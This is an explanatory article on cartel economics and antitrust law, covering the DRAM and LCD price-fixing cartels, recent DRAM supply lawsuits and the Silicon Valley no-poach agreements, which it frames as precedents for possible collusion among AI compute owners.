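# DRAM and LCD price fixing and the Silicon Valley no-poach agreements as precedents for collusion over AI compute

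## What collusion is and when it lasts

Competitors collude when they cooperate to keep prices up, or wages down, and share the gain. Between 1998 and 2006, makers of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the standard working memory of computers) and makers of LCD panels (the liquid-crystal screens in monitors, notebooks and televisions) secretly fixed prices. From about 2005, several Silicon Valley employers agreed not to recruit each other's engineers. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, cites these three cases as a warning about AI compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. It argues that the few companies that own most AI compute now face conditions that favour collusion. Whether the comparison holds depends on what makes collusion possible and why some schemes last for years while others collapse in weeks.

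### Four kinds of conduct

Suppose four cement plants serve one region. Their cement is identical, each plant spends 60 dollars to make and deliver a tonne, and builders buy 10,000 tonnes a year in total. If the plants compete on price, the price falls to about 60 dollars. If all four charge 100 dollars and the builders still buy the same amount, the plants make a combined profit of 400,000 dollars a year, or 100,000 each.

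The simplest way to get there is for the four managers to meet in a hotel and agree on a price of 100 dollars. This makes them a cartel, a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices, output or customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat price fixing among competitors as per se illegal, meaning unlawful without proof of harm, so a prosecutor who can prove the managers' agreement does not also have to prove that the builders overpaid.

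Now suppose that the managers never speak, and each plant posts its price at the gate. One spring, a plant posts a price of 100 dollars and the other three match it. In the autumn, one of them cuts its price to 95, the rest drop to 60 for a month, and nobody undercuts again. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competitors keep prices high by watching and responding to each other's prices, without any agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that "collusion" here refers only to the result, which can look just like a cartel's, and that the firms need not communicate.

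If a builder sues, a US court will probably call the same scene conscious parallelism, which means that firms act alike, knowing of each other's moves, but have not agreed to do so. This is not illegal in itself. Identical price boards and managers who read them do not amount to an agreement, so the builder loses without further evidence that points to one. The Department of Justice acknowledges in *Guideline 3* of its 2023 Merger Guidelines that Section 1 of the Sherman Act often cannot reach tacit coordination, so the US agencies try to prevent it by using Section 7 of the Clayton Act to block mergers that would leave a market prone to it.

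The remaining case is hub-and-spoke collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier or customer instead of directly. Suppose one haulier delivers for all four plants, tells each manager what the others plan to charge, and promises that they will hold at 100 dollars if that manager's plant does too. The legal treatment depends largely on what the haulier tells the plants. Section 1 covers the arrangement if the plants have in effect agreed with one another through the haulier. If the haulier has merely struck four separate bargains, and no plant relies on what the others do, there is no cartel among the plants, and a court would weigh the effects of each contract.

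Recent lawsuits allege that competitors colluded by sharing data through pricing software or a market analyst. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two federal appeals rulings that depended on whether pricing software pools competitors' non-public information. In one, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the Third Circuit held on 29 July 2026 that casino-hotels could plausibly have conspired by feeding confidential price data into common software. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not establish that the hotels colluded. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports a similar allegation by food companies, that sugar refiners have exchanged price and supply data through a market analyst since 2019. Those suits are still pending.

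### Why a member would keep the agreement

A cartel cannot sue a member for breach, so the agreement has to be worth keeping for each member every time it sells. In the cement example, a plant that keeps its price at 100 dollars earns 100,000 dollars this year and every later year. If it secretly offers 99 dollars instead, it takes all the builders and earns almost all of the 400,000 dollars, but only once. The other three plants then cut their prices to 60 dollars, and no plant earns anything above cost again.

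Which is better depends on how much the plant cares about later years. Let d be the weight it puts on the next round of sales, so that a dollar one round from now counts as d dollars today, a dollar two rounds from now as d times d, and so on. With n equal sellers and a total profit of P per round, keeping the agreement is worth P/n × (1 + d + d² + …), which adds up to (P/n)/(1 − d). Undercutting is worth P. The agreement holds if

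(P/n)/(1 − d) ≥ P, which simplifies to d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

P drops out, so the size of the market doesn't affect how easy a cartel is to sustain. That depends on the number of sellers and their patience. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same threshold and point out that extra sellers make collusion harder to sustain for two reasons. Each seller has a smaller share to protect and more sales to take from the others.

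If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today and the plants renegotiate their sales every year, d is 0.9. If they sign two-year contracts instead, the next round is two years away, so d is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

| Equal sellers | d must be at least | Yearly sales (0.9) | Two-year contracts (0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | holds | holds |
| 4 | 0.75 | holds | holds |
| 5 | 0.80 | holds | holds, barely |
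| 6 | 0.83 | holds | fails |

Six sellers can thus sustain a cartel or not depending on nothing more than the length of their contracts.

This result assumes that the sellers make the same product at the same cost, split the profit equally and are equally patient. It also assumes that an undercutter can supply the whole market, which a real cement plant could not, and that rivals notice the cut before the next round and respond with a price war that never ends. Finally, it assumes that the market has no known last round. If it had one, every seller would undercut in that round and, expecting the others to do so, in the round before as well.

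The punishment also has to be believable. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the cheat must lose enough to regret cheating, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to carry out the punishment. Returning to ordinary competition easily meets the second condition but may not hurt the cheat enough. Firms can use harsher methods, as in the European case *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, where shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to run head to head against one targeted rival.

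Taken literally, though, the formula greatly overstates how easily cartels can last. If sales are monthly and the yearly weight is still 0.9, d is about 0.991, and the formula implies that more than a hundred sellers could hold the monopoly price, which nobody expects. The most likely flaw is its assumption that rivals see every price cut at once.

### Catching the cheat

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats collusion as a problem of policing. Any member that can break the agreement in secret gains by doing so, so the others need a way to detect it. In the formula, a delay in detection has the same effect as a longer contract. If six plants sell every year but take two years to detect cheating, the discount factor is again 0.81 and their cartel fails.

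The risk that rivals detect secret discounts depends largely on how many buyers receive them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival hears of any one discount, a seller who gives it to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and one who gives it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Sellers who cheat therefore cut prices for a few large customers rather than many small ones, and Stigler predicted that collusion would often work against small buyers even where it failed against large ones.

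Sellers rarely see a rival's discount directly. Mostly they see customers leave, and customers also leave for ordinary reasons. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to a dice game. A player who loses 20 rounds of 50, where chance would give about 15 losses, may just be unlucky, but a player who loses 400 of 1,000 at the same odds should suspect the die. Stigler calculated how much business a seller who secretly cut prices could take before a rival grew suspicious. With four sellers and 20 regular buyers, 95 per cent of whom normally return to their usual supplier, the cheat could take business from each rival worth about 11 per cent of a seller's average sales. The figure was 2 per cent with 400 buyers, and about 19 per cent with 20 buyers of whom only 80 per cent normally returned. These results come from a model with a somewhat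 arbitrary threshold for suspicion, but they show clearly enough that cheating is easier to detect when there are more buyers and when buyers are more loyal.

In 1984, Green and Porter modeled a cartel whose members see only the market price, which can fall because someone cheated or because demand was weak. Whenever the price drops below a trigger level, the members start a price war of limited length. They do this even when nobody has cheated, because members would be tempted to cheat if low prices never led to a price war. A period of low prices therefore does not prove that a cartel has ended or never existed.

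Stigler observed that the literature on cartels is full of schemes that secret price cutting destroyed. He considered it biased toward these failures because conspiracies that held together are less likely to come to light.

### The conditions that favour collusion

Economists and competition authorities largely agree that collusion is easier when sellers are few and similar, products are interchangeable, prices are visible, sales are small and frequent, entry is difficult, buyers are weak and innovation is slow. Most of these conditions change some part of the calculation above.

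Having few sellers lowers the threshold for d and makes it easier to agree on a price. Collusion is also easier among sellers of similar size, because the smallest seller has the strongest reason to cheat. If two firms split a market 70 to 30, the smaller one needs a d of 0.70 to keep colluding, compared with 0.50 under an even split. Motta (2004), cited in the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, also associates unequal shares with a lower risk of collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that unequal shares are usually a symptom of differences in costs or products, and that those differences are the obstacle to collusion.

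Interchangeable products make collusion easier because sellers have a single price to agree on and retaliation against a cheat is quick and painful. They also make cheating more tempting, because a tiny discount lets a cheat take the whole market. The Department of Justice considers that they help coordination on balance.

When prices are visible, colluding sellers can respond to a price cut sooner. Published bids are an extreme case. Stigler considered sealed government tenders ideal for catching price cutters, because every bidder's price is made public when the bids are opened. Governments publish bids to keep sellers honest, but doing so can also help sellers collude.

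Collusion is easier to sustain when sales are small and frequent, because a seller who cheats on one order gains little compared with the profits it risks. When sales come as one huge contract every few years, cheating is more tempting. Collusion is even harder to police in markets where the big buyers keep changing, such as construction, because sellers can't tell whether a customer went to a rival or was not going to buy again anyway.

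Without barriers to entry, a high price attracts newcomers who compete it away. Even the threat of entry weakens a cartel, because it reduces the expected profit from keeping to the agreement but not the profit from undercutting today. If there is a one in ten chance each year that an entrant will wipe out the cartel's profit, a yearly weight of 0.9 on future profit falls to 0.81, and a cartel of six sellers again fails.

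Buyers are weak when they are many, small and loyal. A strong buyer can undermine collusion by splitting its orders among several sellers so that nobody can tell who is cheating, offering a contract large enough to be worth a price war, or inventing a rival's offer to see who matches it.

Like entry, fast innovation shortens the time a cartel can expect to last, since next year's product may make this year's agreement worthless. *Collusion Along the Learning Curve* (Asmat, 2016) describes a second way innovation can weaken collusion. In some industries a firm's costs fall as it produces more, and they fall fastest on new products. Cheating on a new product therefore brings a firm lower future costs as well as extra sales. The DRAM cartel gives some support to this idea. Asmat, an economist at the Department of Justice, estimated that its members cut output more on an old generation of chips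 than on newer ones.

US merger policy arranges these factors a little differently, with the Department of Justice putting three above the rest: high concentration, past coordination or attempts at it in the same market, and the loss of a "maverick", a firm that habitually disrupts the others. Any one of them can be enough for the agencies to conclude that a market is susceptible. Failed attempts count too, because the obstacles did not deter the firms from trying. The 2023 merger guidelines, which set out this approach, date from the Biden administration but are still in effect. Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to his staff as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), clarified the standards for reviewing deals, and the FTC announced that it was keeping the 2023 text, explaining that rewriting guidelines is slow and costly. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026),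 which covers the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as the current rules.

Ivaldi and colleagues stress that theory can identify markets where collusion could last but cannot predict in which of them it will occur. A market may therefore meet every condition on the list and remain competitive.

### How leniency changes the sum

Leniency is immunity from prosecution or fines for the first cartel member to confess and cooperate. It affects the same comparison between staying in the cartel and cheating on it.

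Go back to the four cement plants and let d be 0.8. Staying loyal is worth 100,000/(1 − 0.8), or 500,000 dollars, and undercutting is worth 400,000, so the cartel holds. Now add a 15 per cent chance that each plant will eventually pay a fine of one million dollars for what it has already done, an expected cost of 150,000. Without leniency the fine barely matters to the choice. The plant faces it either way, and loyalty still wins by 350,000 to 250,000. With leniency, the plant can undercut the others and confess on the same day. It keeps the full 400,000 and escapes the fine, while loyalty is still worth only 350,000. The cartel breaks. (The example leaves out civil damages, and the further fines that a continuing cartel would risk.)

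Because only the first to confess gets immunity, each member also has to worry about the other three. A manager who would be happy to stay in the cartel may confess because he suspects someone else is about to. The Department of Justice also rewards whistleblowers for tips about cartels, according to Mayer Brown, so the members have to worry about their staff as well.

Leniency can occasionally help a cartel, because a member who discovers cheating can threaten to report everyone, which is a harsher punishment than a price war. Leniency also does nothing against tacit collusion, because a manager who has only read the prices posted at the other plants' gates has no crime to confess.

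## The DRAM and LCD price-fixing cartels

From 1998 to 2002, managers at the DRAM makers committed a crime by telling one another what they planned to charge the big computer companies and coordinating their quotes. *Antitrust* (2010), the European Commission's press release on its fines, lists ten participants: Micron of the United States, Samsung and Hynix of South Korea, Infineon of Germany, Nanya of Taiwan, and the Japanese firms NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba and Elpida.

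### How the memory makers fixed prices

Asmat counts eleven cartel members, including firms that private plaintiffs had named. Memory makers release a denser chip every two or three years and sell several generations at once. Between 1998 and 2002, the cartel's members made on average 76 per cent of 16-megabit chips, 90 per cent of 64-megabit chips and 97 per cent of 128-megabit chips. Those three generations brought in 93 per cent of the industry's revenue.

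By the formula for equal sellers, a cartel with eleven members needs a d of at least 0.91, so it can last only if its members sell often and notice cheating quickly.

The members mostly talked in pairs. Mid-level managers told their sales staff to contact counterparts at rival firms about the prices they were quoting, and senior executives met in person to discuss production and supply cuts. Asmat found emails in the court record that mention a shared spreadsheet of the firms' price targets. Plaintiffs in a civil suit quoted a message in which a Mr. Chang confirmed an agreement to raise the price to three dollars a chip.

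The cartel concentrated on a handful of customers. According to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), Samsung conspired from 1 April 1999 to 15 June 2002 to fix the price of DRAM sold to Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway. Stigler would have expected the agreement to fail first with these buyers, because they were few and large. The members seem to have understood this, since prosecutors charged Samsung with exchanging sales information on these customers to monitor and enforce the agreed prices. It is less clear how members responded to cheating, because Asmat found no description of a punishment scheme in the evidence, and no named instance of cheating.

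### The price war of 2001

The firms began talking because they had too much capacity, and they cooperated to raise prices from the second quarter of 1999 until the first quarter of 2001. Asmat, relying on a 2014 account by the economist Roger Noll, calls April to November 2001 the "Kill Hynix" phase, when the other members cut prices to drive Hynix, which was short of money, out of the market. State-owned banks rescued Hynix, and the members went back to fixing prices.

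In Green and Porter's model, price wars deter cartel members from cheating, but the 2001 price war had a different purpose. If Hynix had closed, the survivors could have divided its sales, and a smaller cartel would have been easier to sustain. The members kept talking throughout the price war. According to the civil plaintiffs, executives of two members other than Hynix discussed in September 2001 taking supply off the market if Hynix got new funding and the other members did the same. US prosecutors accordingly charged the whole period as one conspiracy, although the members were not holding prices up for about a fifth of it.

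Prices often fell even when the members were cooperating. In a 2006 plea agreement, one firm admitted that the conspirators had agreed to slow the decline in prices, with "varying levels of effectiveness". An economist for the civil plaintiffs used monthly data and the manufacturers' confidential costs to estimate how much output the cartel had withheld. His 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 13.6 per cent. Other economists have estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the price of DRAM reduces the amount sold by about 1 per cent, so the cartel probably raised prices by a similar percentage.

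### Old chips and new chips

Asmat tested whether cheating is most profitable on new chips, where makers still have the most to learn. He used quarterly shipments by every DRAM maker from 1997 to 2011, broken down by generation. For each generation, he took the change in cartel members' output during the collusive periods and subtracted the change in outsiders' output. He counted the "Kill Hynix" months as competitive. Outsiders are a useful comparison because they expand to fill the gap when members hold back supply. Asmat also adjusted for each firm's past production, its move to the next generation and sales of personal computers. As a check, he compared firms that later joined the cartel with firms that didn't in 1997 and 1998, before it began, and found no significant difference.

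Cartel members' output of the 16-megabit chip, the oldest of the three, fell by about 46 per cent relative to outsiders', partly because outsiders expanded. If members' cuts and outsiders' growth each account for half of that gap, total output of the chip fell by between 3.1 and 24.6 per cent. Asmat could not detect any reduction for the 64-megabit and 128-megabit chips. The statistical evidence that they differed from the 16-megabit chip is strong for the 128-megabit chip and weaker for the 64-megabit one. In the first phase, the price of the 16-megabit chip rose by up to 25 per cent, while the prices of the two newer chips fell.

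This result is surprising because members controlled 97 per cent of the output of the newest chip and only 76 per cent of the oldest, so the usual checklist would predict the opposite. But the estimate for the newest chip is fragile because its comparison group is six small firms that together produced only 3 per cent of output.

Other explanations don't involve cheating. Members may have wanted to produce plenty of new chips to keep outsiders from gaining a foothold, or their executives may have lacked the data to negotiate cuts. Asmat therefore looked for signs of cheating itself. The first firms to make a new generation usually remain its largest producers, but a firm that cheats by secretly expanding output would overtake others. In five of the six generations he plotted, the correlation between a firm's order of entry and its later rank was between 0.65 and 0.83. For the sixth, the 128-megabit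 chip, it was 0.43. Asmat considers this consistent with cheating, but the war against Hynix could also have changed the ranking. The chip came out around the time the cartel began, so the four years he examined probably include that war.

The study examines how stable a cartel is and can't explain why one forms. Asmat notes that authorities have uncovered cartels in several innovative industries, including auto parts, capacitors, disk drives and three kinds of memory chip, and that some of these industries have high barriers to entry and do joint research. Innovation evidently doesn't prevent collusion, and may only delay it until a product matures. A mature product can still be worth a lot. The 256-megabit chip, the first generation after the cartel, earned its largest share of industry revenue when most of the learning was probably over.

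### What ended the memory cartel and what it cost

The cartel ended in June 2002, when the Department of Justice served a subpoena on Micron. Alfred Censullo, one of Micron's regional sales managers, withheld and altered documents that the subpoena covered. Micron revealed the cartel to the European Commission that same year and received full immunity there. It also obtained leniency in the United States, according to SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026). This sequence suggests that Micron came forward only after the investigation had reached it. If so, the offer of leniency did not end the cartel, though it did affect which members paid fines.

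| Company | US fine ($ million) | EU fine (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 300 | 145.7 |
| Hynix | 185 | 51.5 |
| Infineon | 160 | 56.7 |
| Elpida | 84 | 8.5 (shared with NEC and Hitachi) |
| Micron | 0 | 0 |

The US fines add up to 729 million dollars. In Europe, further fines on NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi and Nanya brought the total to 331 million euros. The Commission also reduced the fines of firms that cooperated after Micron, with larger reductions for those that cooperated earlier: 45 per cent for Infineon, 27 per cent for Hynix and 18 per cent for Samsung. Four Infineon executives served between four and six months in prison and paid 250,000 dollars each. Censullo pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and served six months of home detention.

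The companies also paid civil damages. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Dodge DRAM Price Fixing Lawsuit* (2022) mentions a $345 million settlement in 2006, which brings the total with the US fines to about $1.07 billion. Americans bought $7.7 billion worth of DRAM in 2004. If sales ran at that rate throughout the period covered by the charge, they came to almost $25 billion, and a price increase of a little over 4 per cent would have covered the fines and the settlement. The plaintiffs' estimate of the withheld output is compatible with a larger or smaller increase, so it isn't clear that the cartel lost money.

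### The LCD cartel

The DRAM investigation did not deter Samsung from fixing the price of LCD panels. In the autumn of 2001, it had joined a cartel with five other panel makers: LG Display, also of South Korea, and the Taiwanese firms AU Optronics, Chi Mei, Chunghwa Picture Tubes and HannStar. They kept meeting for more than three years after the DRAM subpoena.

The panel makers were more organised than the memory makers, who had talked in pairs. They met every month in hotel conference rooms, karaoke bars and tea rooms around Taiwan, according to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan-Based AU Optronics Corporation Sentenced to Pay $500 Million Criminal Fine*. Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, counted around 60 meetings in a statement quoted in BetaNews' *EU fines LCD price fixing cartel $857M, Samsung given immunity* (2010). The firms agreed on price ranges and minimum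 prices. They also shared their production plans and how much of their capacity they were using, which would have made it harder for one of them to expand unnoticed. The surviving logs of these "crystal meetings" include the target prices. Asmat suggests that researchers could identify any cheats by comparing those targets with what each firm charged.

WiredGov's *Antitrust* (2010), a reprint of the European Commission's announcement, records that Samsung was the first to inform the Commission of the LCD cartel and paid no fine. In October 2005, the year before the Commission's investigation began, Samsung had agreed to pay the largest of the DRAM fines, while Micron was not fined. Samsung may have learned from that experience to confess early.

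AU Optronics fought the US charges. In March 2012, after an eight-week trial, a San Francisco jury convicted the company, its American subsidiary and two former executives of conspiracy. The conspiracy ran from September 2001 to December 2006, according to the indictment, and the jury found that the conspirators had gained at least $500 million from it. Prosecutors asked for a fine of $1 billion, twice the gain. Judge Susan Illston imposed $500 million, which equalled the largest antitrust fine on any company in US history. She sentenced the former president, Hsuan Bin Chen, and the former executive vice president, Hui Hsiung, to three years in prison each, and ordered the company to advertise its conviction in three trade publications.

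The jury's figure of 500 million dollars is a minimum, not an estimate of the overcharge. By the end of the conspiracy, worldwide panel sales were 70 billion dollars a year, so a gain of only 500 million over five years would imply that the cartel barely affected prices. The true gain may have been many times larger.

By the time of that sentence, US courts had fined eight companies a total of 1.39 billion dollars, nearly twice the DRAM total. Twelve executives had been sentenced to an average of about 13 months in prison, compared with the four to six months that Infineon's managers served. The Commission fined the five firms other than Samsung 649 million euros. Agence Europe's *€648 million fine imposed on LCD panel producers* (2010) lists 300 million for Chimei InnoLux, the successor to Chi Mei, 215 million for LG Display and 117 million for AU Optronics. LG Display appealed, arguing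 for partial immunity. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, and in 2015 upheld a slightly reduced fine of 210 million.

### Parallel cuts without a meeting

Both cartels left evidence in the form of emails, logs or witnesses. A class action filed in 2018 tested how a court would treat a claim of collusion without such evidence. Buyers of devices containing DRAM accused Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) of jointly cutting supply to raise prices between 2016 and 2018.

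The suit ended before the plaintiffs could demand documents. Simpson Thacher (2022), one of the defence firms, reports that Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the claims in September 2019 and, after the plaintiffs rewrote them, again in November 2020. According to the court order on FindLaw, he accepted that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged simultaneous supply cuts but found that their claims lacked "plus factors", meaning facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions that happen to match.

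The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal in March 2022. It considered eight alleged plus factors, individually and together, and concluded that "lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior" was the more likely explanation, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The judges gave some weight to the companies' criminal past, writing that the overlap with the earlier cartel supported the plaintiffs' theory. But they found that the allegations as a whole suggested nothing more than conscious parallelism, according to the passage quoted in Morrison & Foerster's *This Week at the Ninth*. In May the full court declined to rehear the case.

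This standard is hard for outsiders to meet. The public could not have seen the spreadsheet of price targets that the first DRAM cartel shared, and a buyer who sued in 2001 based on prices alone might have lost as well. But a lower standard would expose every firm in a concentrated industry to years of litigation for responding sensibly to its rivals.

In June 2026, 14 consumers and three small computer businesses sued the same three companies in *Garciaguirre v. Samsung*. The plaintiffs allege that the companies have restricted the supply of conventional DRAM since October 2022, first by cutting production within months of one another and then by moving capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM used beside AI chips. In a single quarter of 2025, all three announced that they would wind down DDR4, an older memory standard. Prices rose by almost 700 per cent. According to Infobae's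 *Una jueza dejó avanzar la demanda contra Samsung, SK Hynix y Micron* (2026), SK Hynix had 33.2 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 32.6 and Micron 25.7.

The plaintiffs mainly argue that such prices should have led at least one company to build capacity and take customers from the other two, but that none did. They add that outsiders can't fill the gap. VGC's *Judge throws out RAM makers’ attempt to dismiss lawsuit* reports their claims that a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and that US export controls keep Chinese producers from buying current equipment.

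The companies reply that each acted in its own interest under the same market pressures, and that the case repeats the one they won in 2022. HBM was more profitable, so each had reason to switch to it whatever the others did. The slump in demand in late 2022 is also a plausible reason for the first cuts.

On 14 November 2026 Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the suit. The companies had quoted Judge Richard Posner's line that competitors in concentrated markets watch each other like hawks. Wise answered that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation". The most detailed account of her reasoning is Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, which has been openly hostile to the memory makers. By that account, she agreed with the companies that the move to HBM proved nothing by itself and that the market's structure was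 neutral, and she gave no weight to remarks on investor calls or meetings at trade conferences.

Other allegations persuaded Wise. SK Hynix and Micron, the smaller firms by the plaintiffs' account, had cut production first, which was risky if Samsung did not follow. All three had signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused them to large buyers of conventional DRAM. The companies had not adequately explained why they all abandoned DDR4 in the same quarter. In January 2026 all three had also begun asking customers nearly identical screening questions, which she thought strongly supported an inference of conspiracy. She also counted the guilty pleas of the 2000s in the plaintiffs' favour.

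These allegations differ in strength. Refusing long-term contracts makes sense for any seller who expects prices to keep rising. The failure to build is harder to assess. Three equal sellers need a d of at least 0.67 to collude, with or without an agreement. If rivals need three years to respond to a new factory, a yearly weight of 0.9 gives a d of 0.73, and all three could hold off building just by watching each other. If rivals need four years, d drops to 0.66, which is too low to sustain collusion. The screening questions look like the best evidence of contact, because three companies are unlikely to arrive at the same wording by watching each other's prices. They might still have copied it from a common source, such as a customer who received all three versions.

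Wise did not decide whether the companies colluded. At this stage the plaintiffs only had to allege facts that fit coordination better than separate decisions, and did not have to rule out an innocent explanation. The companies must answer the complaint by 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is set for 12 January 2027.

On 15 July 2026, South Korean prosecutors raided the local operations of Rambus, Montage and Renesas (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*). The criminal investigation concerns suspected price fixing in the small chips that connect AI processors to high-speed memory. None of the three firms is a defendant in *Garciaguirre*.

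## The Silicon Valley agreements not to recruit

The memory and panel makers colluded as sellers, but employers can also collude as buyers of labour. Companies that need the same engineers bid up those engineers' pay, and all of the companies save money if they stop. They can agree on a salary, which is wage fixing, or each can set its own pay but promise not to recruit from the others, which is a no-poach agreement.

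Suppose a software company employs engineers who each bring in 30,000 dollars a year more than they cost, and it is considering a raise of 1,000 dollars a year. A thousand of them would stay without the raise, so giving it to them costs a million dollars. Another 40 would leave for a rival that has called them unless they get the raise. The company earns 29,000 dollars on each one it keeps, or 1.16 million in all, so the raise pays for itself. If the rival promises to stop calling, only 20 engineers still have an outside offer. The raise would then bring in 580,000 dollars, less than the million it costs, so the company drops it. Every engineer who stays earns 1,000 dollars a year less as a result, even though the companies never agreed on wages.

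*Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2019), an early draft by the economist Matthew Gibson, models three firms that each set one wage to keep their own staff and another to attract other firms' staff. A no-poach pact between two of them lowers both wages if workers become much less productive when they move, or if moving costs are high compared with the productivity gain. The pact then also lowers wages at the third firm, which is not part of it. But if moving costs are low or moving makes workers more productive, the two firms pay more to those who stay, and average pay may not fall. Determining whether a particular pact reduced pay therefore requires data.

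### Five pacts between six companies

In September 2010 the US government sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010), which contains the complaint and explains the proposed settlement, describes five agreements not to "cold call" another company's employees, meaning to contact them when they had not applied for a job. Some of the six companies made such calls even though they received an extraordinary number of applications, because the people with the rarest skills already had jobs and often ignored other kinds of recruiting.

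| Companies | In force no later than | How they carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | Apple kept a "Do Not Call List"; Adobe kept a list of "Companies that are off limits" |
| Apple and Google | 2006 | Each put the other on its do-not-call list |
| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | Apple listed Pixar; Pixar told its personnel staff to keep a paper trail |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google listed Intuit; Intuit remained free to call Google's staff |
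| Google and Intel | September 2007 | Google listed Intel; Intel instructed its personnel staff |

Senior executives made and directly enforced the agreements. None of the agreements had an end date or any limit by location, job or product, and the companies did not tell their employees about them.

Apple complained to Google about its recruiting in February 2006 and March 2007, and both times Google investigated internally and reported back. Intuit complained too, and Google replied each time that it had found no violation. Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, quotes an exchange in which Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, asked his counterpart at Google, Eric Schmidt, to make its recruiters stop. Schmidt apologised and promised that the recruiter who had contacted an Apple employee would lose her job "within the hour", and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

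These companies could detect cheating much more easily than the sellers Stigler described, who could hide their discounts. An employer can hardly hide where a new engineer used to work, and anyone who receives a forbidden call can tell a manager. Each pact also had only two members, and the formula for equal sellers requires a d of only 0.5 for two firms. That formula assumes a cheater wins the whole market, while a company that breaks a no-poach pact gains only a few engineers.

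According to the Justice Department, Adobe accepted Apple's request for an agreement because refusing was likely to bring retaliation and heavy competition for its staff. Apple could make that threat because it was free to recruit from Adobe at any time. The threat of retaliation, which keeps cartel members from breaking an agreement, also helped to create this one.

### Why the department called the pacts illegal in themselves

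Some of the six companies worked together on real projects, and companies that do so often promise not to recruit the people involved. Without such a promise, a company might refuse to lend its best engineers for fear of losing them. US law can allow the promise if it is ancillary, meaning reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration. A court then weighs its benefits against its harm.

The department argued that this reasoning could not justify the five pacts, because they covered every employee, including those with little or no connection to any joint work, and because the companies had collaborated successfully with others under narrower hiring restrictions or none. The department therefore considered the pacts "naked" restraints, which are per se illegal.

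The department's main precedents came from agreements about customers and suppliers. In *Cooperative Theaters of Ohio*, two booking agents for cinemas had agreed not to solicit each other's customers. They argued that they could still accept anyone who came to them unasked, but a federal appeals court held that they had divided up the market. In a 1991 case, another appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had agreed not to bid for each other's former billboard sites. The department saw no reason to treat agreements about employees differently.

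No court tested the argument in the government's case, because the companies settled on the day the department sued. Intel and Intuit denied breaking the law. According to *Tech companies settle DOJ hiring inquiry* (Tessler, 2010), Google said that the pacts had not stopped motivated people from finding better pay and that it had hired hundreds of workers from the other five companies. Those hires are compatible with the complaint, which concerned recruiters' calls, not job applications. They don't show that pay was unaffected, since many engineers get a raise because of an offer they never accept.

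### A decree for the government, money for the employees

The government's civil case ended on 17 March 2011 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, according to the Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al*. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them for five years from making or enforcing such agreements with anyone, or pressing another company to adopt one. They could still promise not to recruit from a partner in a real collaboration, but the agreement had to identify the project and the employees it covered, and include an end date.

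Five software engineers began a private class action in 2011. Judge Lucy Koh certified a class of about 64,000 people who had worked in technical, creative and research jobs between 2005 and 2009. Three of the defendants, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm, settled for $20 million. The other four, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe, then offered $324.5 million.

Koh rejected that offer in August 2014. By her calculation, the average employee would have received about 3,750 dollars (Mondaq). Michael Devine, one of the named plaintiffs, had objected to the deal, and Koh agreed with him. She pointed out that the class would recover proportionally less than it had from the first three companies, although its case had since grown stronger (quoted in Top Class Actions). In September 2015 she approved a settlement of 415 million dollars, or about 5,800 dollars per employee, according to Fox Business' *Judge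 approves $415 million settlement*.

### How much pay the employees lost

Gibson estimated the loss using salaries that workers posted on the website Glassdoor between 2007 and 2018. He compared eight companies that had at least one pact (the six defendants, Lucasfilm and eBay) with others in the same industries, most often Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. He adjusted for differences in pay between jobs and looked at how the pay gap between the two groups changed after the government's investigation ended the pacts in 2009.

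While the pacts ran, salaries at the eight companies were about 5 per cent lower, relative to the comparison group, than they were later. The gap had closed by 2012. A later version, *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024), estimates 5.6 per cent. Stock bonuses fell by much more, about 40 per cent in the 2021 paper, but far fewer users reported them. The employees' expert had estimated the loss in total pay at 1.6 to 20.1 per cent, depending on the company and year, with most of his figures below 10.

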